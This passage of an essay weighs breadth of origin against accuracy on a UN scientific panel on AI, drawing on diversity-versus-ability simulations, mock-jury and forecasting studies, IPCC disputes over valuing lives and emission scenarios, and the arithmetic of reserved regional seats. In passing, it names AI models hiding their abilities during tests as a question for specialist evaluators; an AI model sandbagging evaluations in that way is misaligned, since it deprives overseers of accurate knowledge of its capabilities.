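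Page and the economist Daniel Kuehn replied that the error in the theorem was easy to repair, and Kuehn argued that most of the political uses of the result survived. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation and found that the random group won 97.6% of the time. They also answered the point about randomness by building groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible. These groups beat random ones, so the benefit came from the range of approaches, which Hong and Page's measure of diversity had captured badly.

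But further experiments by Grim and colleagues weaken the case against experts. On a completely random landscape, a solver that does well on one problem does no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring values similar, as they are in problems where a good method brings steady progress, skill carried over between landscapes. Groups of the best solvers then beat random groups by a small but consistent margin. Random groups regained the lead when a wider range of step sizes was available, and larger group sizes also favoured them.

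Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that the models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability, which seems right. The simulations give a reason to distrust any panel whose members all have the same strengths, but they can't show how many seats each region should get.

### What changes when the group changes

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Samuel Sommers found that mock juries of four white and two Black members discussed a trial for longer than all-white juries, raised more facts from the case and made fewer factual mistakes. Much of the difference came from the white jurors, who were more careful on mixed juries. A panel might therefore gain from a varied membership even if the newcomers said little, though a few dozen American mock juries are weak evidence about scientists from 37 countries.

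Forecasting studies give more support to choosing experts for ability. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that averaging the five judges with the best recent records worked well across dozens of sets of economic forecasts and laboratory estimates, even when the whole crowd or the single best judge performed badly. But the method needs records of past accuracy, which few AI experts have, and fame and seniority are weak substitutes.

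*Forecasting* (2020), a large review of research on prediction, reports that both expertise and diversity improve an average estimate. Diversity helps when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors then partly cancel. But averaging probabilities from a diverse group tends to produce a result that is too cautious. Suppose two experts start from even odds, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 80%. The average is 80%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify about 94%. A broad panel that settles on a middle figure may therefore understate what its members jointly know, and readers would learn more from the separate estimates and the reasons for them.

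Discussion also reduces the diversity of opinion. When people see one another's estimates, their answers become more alike and the group can become less accurate, according to research that Davis-Stober and colleagues cite. But members who share their sources each end up better informed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A panel can keep some diversity and still share information by asking members to write down their estimates before they talk. The UN AI Panel's frequent meetings have probably already made its members' views more alike, whatever their nationalities.

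### The price of a life and the cheapest way to cut emissions

The IPCC has had two disputes in which people from outside the usual circle of authors challenged assumptions that specialists had treated as technical.

In the mid-1990s, economists writing about the social costs of climate change drew on studies that valued a death in a poor country at about a tenth of a death in a rich one. The figures were based on what people could pay to reduce their risks, so they put a lower value on the lives of poorer people. India and other developing countries objected strongly. The economists refused to change their chapter, but governments approved a summary that did not endorse the figures. The arithmetic was correct, but the objectors had noticed that the standard method contained a moral judgment. A panel of economists who all used that method was unlikely to question it.

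The more recent dispute is about emission scenarios. Researchers produce these with large models of the economy, energy and land use, which typically calculate the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit. A handful of model families, mostly from Europe, the United States and Japan, account for most of the scenarios in the IPCC's sixth assessment. Three researchers in India, Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, examined 556 of them in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2024). They found that in these scenarios, regions with about 60% of the world's people would still have below-average incomes in 2050, and energy use would remain very unequal, while poorer regions made large cuts in emissions. They argue that the scenarios build today's inequality into the future and ignore rich countries' greater responsibility for past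 emissions.

Modellers reply that a scenario shows where cutting emissions costs least, and that who should pay is a separate question. Shonali Pachauri and colleagues, in *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* (2022), used modelled investment needs to calculate how much rich regions would owe poorer ones under different principles of fairness. Modellers add that income growth is an input to the models, taken from projections they don't present as desirable, and that the IPCC collects scenarios from the published literature instead of commissioning them, so it can't assess a fairer scenario that nobody has produced.

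The distinction between where emissions are cut and who pays for the cuts is sound, but it depends on transfers of money that rich countries have so far mostly failed to make. A minister who sees a chart with steep cuts in South Asia may also reasonably take it as advice. In the IPCC's 2022 summary on mitigation, governments and authors agreed to warn that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity. The warning helps readers, but it doesn't add the missing scenarios that would make such assumptions.

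More southern authors would not necessarily have changed the numbers, since a modeller in Delhi who minimises global costs with the same inputs gets much the same answer as one in Vienna. Researchers' origins seem to have affected which assumptions they questioned. The decisive choices also came years before the IPCC appointed its authors, when modelling teams decided what to build and funders decided whom to pay.

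### Who knows what about AI

Knowledge of the most advanced AI systems is highly concentrated. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how a few companies, mainly American and Chinese, control the infrastructure and lead the research. They cite estimates that industry produces 55% of notable AI models and that 42% of top-tier AI researchers work abroad. Developers often know the most about how these systems behave before release, and many of their results are unpublished.

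Knowledge about the effects of AI is spread much more widely. A Kenyan clinician may know that a chatbot misunderstands how patients describe pain in Kikuyu, and a Brazilian lawyer may have seen a benefits system reject people without a fixed address. Okolo and Raji note that poor connectivity and a lack of computing power make it harder to collect and process local data, so AI systems under-represent the languages and values of developing countries. Outside experts cannot find such failures in the literature if nobody has written them down.

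People from different places also identify different risks. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has four categories: environmental risks, risks from the systems themselves, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. The environmental risks include electronic waste and the water that data centres use. A panel drawn only from AI laboratories might eventually cover these subjects, but would probably start with others.

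The best case for a small expert body is its speed and depth. AI capabilities can change within months, and ten specialists can read new test results and publish a judgment before a panel of 40 has agreed on an outline. Few people can check the answers to some questions, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or hide its abilities during a test. These questions should be judged by people who have run such tests. Adding members who cannot assess the evidence would bring the panel closer to v = 4 than to v = 1.5. A small group also has less need to weaken its findings to get every member to sign.

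But the same concentration also weakens that case. Ten specialists who trained in the same few laboratories, use the same tests and hold shares in the same few companies may have both a high r and a common bias. They might overrate the technology because they work on it, or overrate its dangers because people with that worry chose the field. In either case, their agreement would look like strong evidence but be worth little more than one opinion.

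A broad expert body draws on more kinds of evidence, and governments are more likely to use its findings. But it works more slowly, and the more subjects it covers, the fewer specialists it has for each. Joris de Mooij writes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the inclusivity that gives the AI Dialogue its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder. This is less of a problem for a scientific panel, because its members do not represent governments and can report a disagreement without resolving it.

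Much of the conflict between breadth of origin and accuracy disappears when expertise is judged by the specific question. On Hausa speech recognition in rural clinics, a Nigerian linguist is the specialist and is more accurate than a frontier AI researcher in San Francisco. Breadth of origin reduces accuracy mainly when a panel gives people an equal say on questions outside their knowledge.

### Experts who draft, and others who ask and check

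Dividing the work is one way to get more breadth and more accuracy. A wide group decides which questions matter, specialists answer them, and a wide group reviews the draft. Cash and colleagues describe a similar division in the first US National Assessment of climate change, where regional groups of citizens, businesses and officials helped set the agenda and a more selective group of experts then did the analysis.

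The other example is a long collaboration over groundwater in south-west Nebraska. Farmers and state managers said what they wanted to know, such as how a pumping limit would affect the water level. Federal and university scientists built the models and kept control of peer review, while local technicians supplied well measurements. A district manager and an agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens. In parts of Texas without such links, managers who were ready to limit pumping lacked the evidence to persuade local people. The comparison suggests the go-betweens mattered, but the districts may have differed in other ways.

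The IPCC already divides its work in a similar way. Governments agree on the outline, scientists write, and anyone with relevant expertise can comment. The scenario dispute shows where this arrangement fails. Reviewers can add a warning to a scenario, but they can't add a different scenario at that stage because building one takes a modelling team several years. Broad review helps find hidden value judgments and missing references, but it is a poor way to get evidence that nobody has gathered.

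Tests of AI systems may come to play the role that scenarios play in climate assessments. If nearly all the tests are in English and cover the concerns of a few laboratories, the UN AI Panel will have little else to assess, and reviewers in Dakar or La Paz will be able to point out the gap but not fill it. Filling it would require money and computing time, before the review begins, for researchers who can test systems in their own languages. This might do more for the accuracy of the panel's 2028 report than adding three members would.

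Whoever sets the questions can also misuse that power. Governments might prefer questions about training schemes to questions about surveillance, and companies might prefer questions about benefits to questions about risks. Specialists therefore need the right to add questions. Authors also need to give reasons when they reject reviewers' comments, or the consultation will seem like a formality.

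The UN AI Panel could adopt most of this without a new resolution, since it can form working groups and consult outside experts. A group on dangerous capabilities could consist almost entirely of people who have tested for them, and a group on public services could draw on teachers, nurses and linguists. Members would give a confidence level only for questions they had worked on, and the report would show where specialists and reviewers still disagreed. Readers could then see whether a dispute was about facts or values, which is often unclear from a single agreed sentence.

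### How much accuracy a reserved seat costs

Many good people never compete for a place on an expert panel, because they can't afford unpaid work, can't get a visa or never heard of the call. Improving regional balance therefore doesn't always mean giving up some of the best people. Suppose two regions have 100 candidates each, equally good on average and equally varied, and these obstacles remove 60 from the second region regardless of ability. On average, three of the ten best people are then missing. Removing the obstacles would raise the second region's share of a ten-member panel from about three to five and would also improve the panel.

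Reserving seats by region lowers the average ability of the people selected if candidates' average ability differs between regions, but the loss may be small. Suppose that 2,600 people apply for 40 seats, about as many as applied to the UN AI Panel, and that half come from each of two regions. Ability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both regions, but the second region's average is half a standard deviation lower. These values are invented and don't describe any real region. The best 40 candidates would include about 31 from the first region and nine from the second, and their ability would average 2.34 standard deviations above the first region's mean. If each region had 20 reserved seats, the average would be 2.27. The loss is only 0.07 standard deviations because both regions have many more strong candidates than seats.

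If the second region supplies only 100 of the 2,600 applicants, filling 20 seats from those 100 would lower the panel's average by about 0.7, ten times as much as in the previous case. Obstacles that keep people from applying therefore make regional balance look more damaging to the panel's average than it needs to be, and critics can then cite that damage as a reason not to seek balance.

Selectors also can't rank applicants as precisely as these examples assume. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, according to figures in Arbuzov. Judging a career is different from judging a paper, but hardly easier. If two careful selection panels would choose quite different sets of 40 people, using region to decide between applicants of similar standing loses very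 little.

The trade-off between breadth and accuracy is strongest in narrow technical subjects, such as the inner workings of the largest models, where most qualified people have worked at one of a few companies or institutes. Requiring regional balance in every working group would make work on these subjects less accurate, at least for now. Developing more experts elsewhere takes doctoral places, computing power and jobs, and a panel's three-year term is too short to create many of these.
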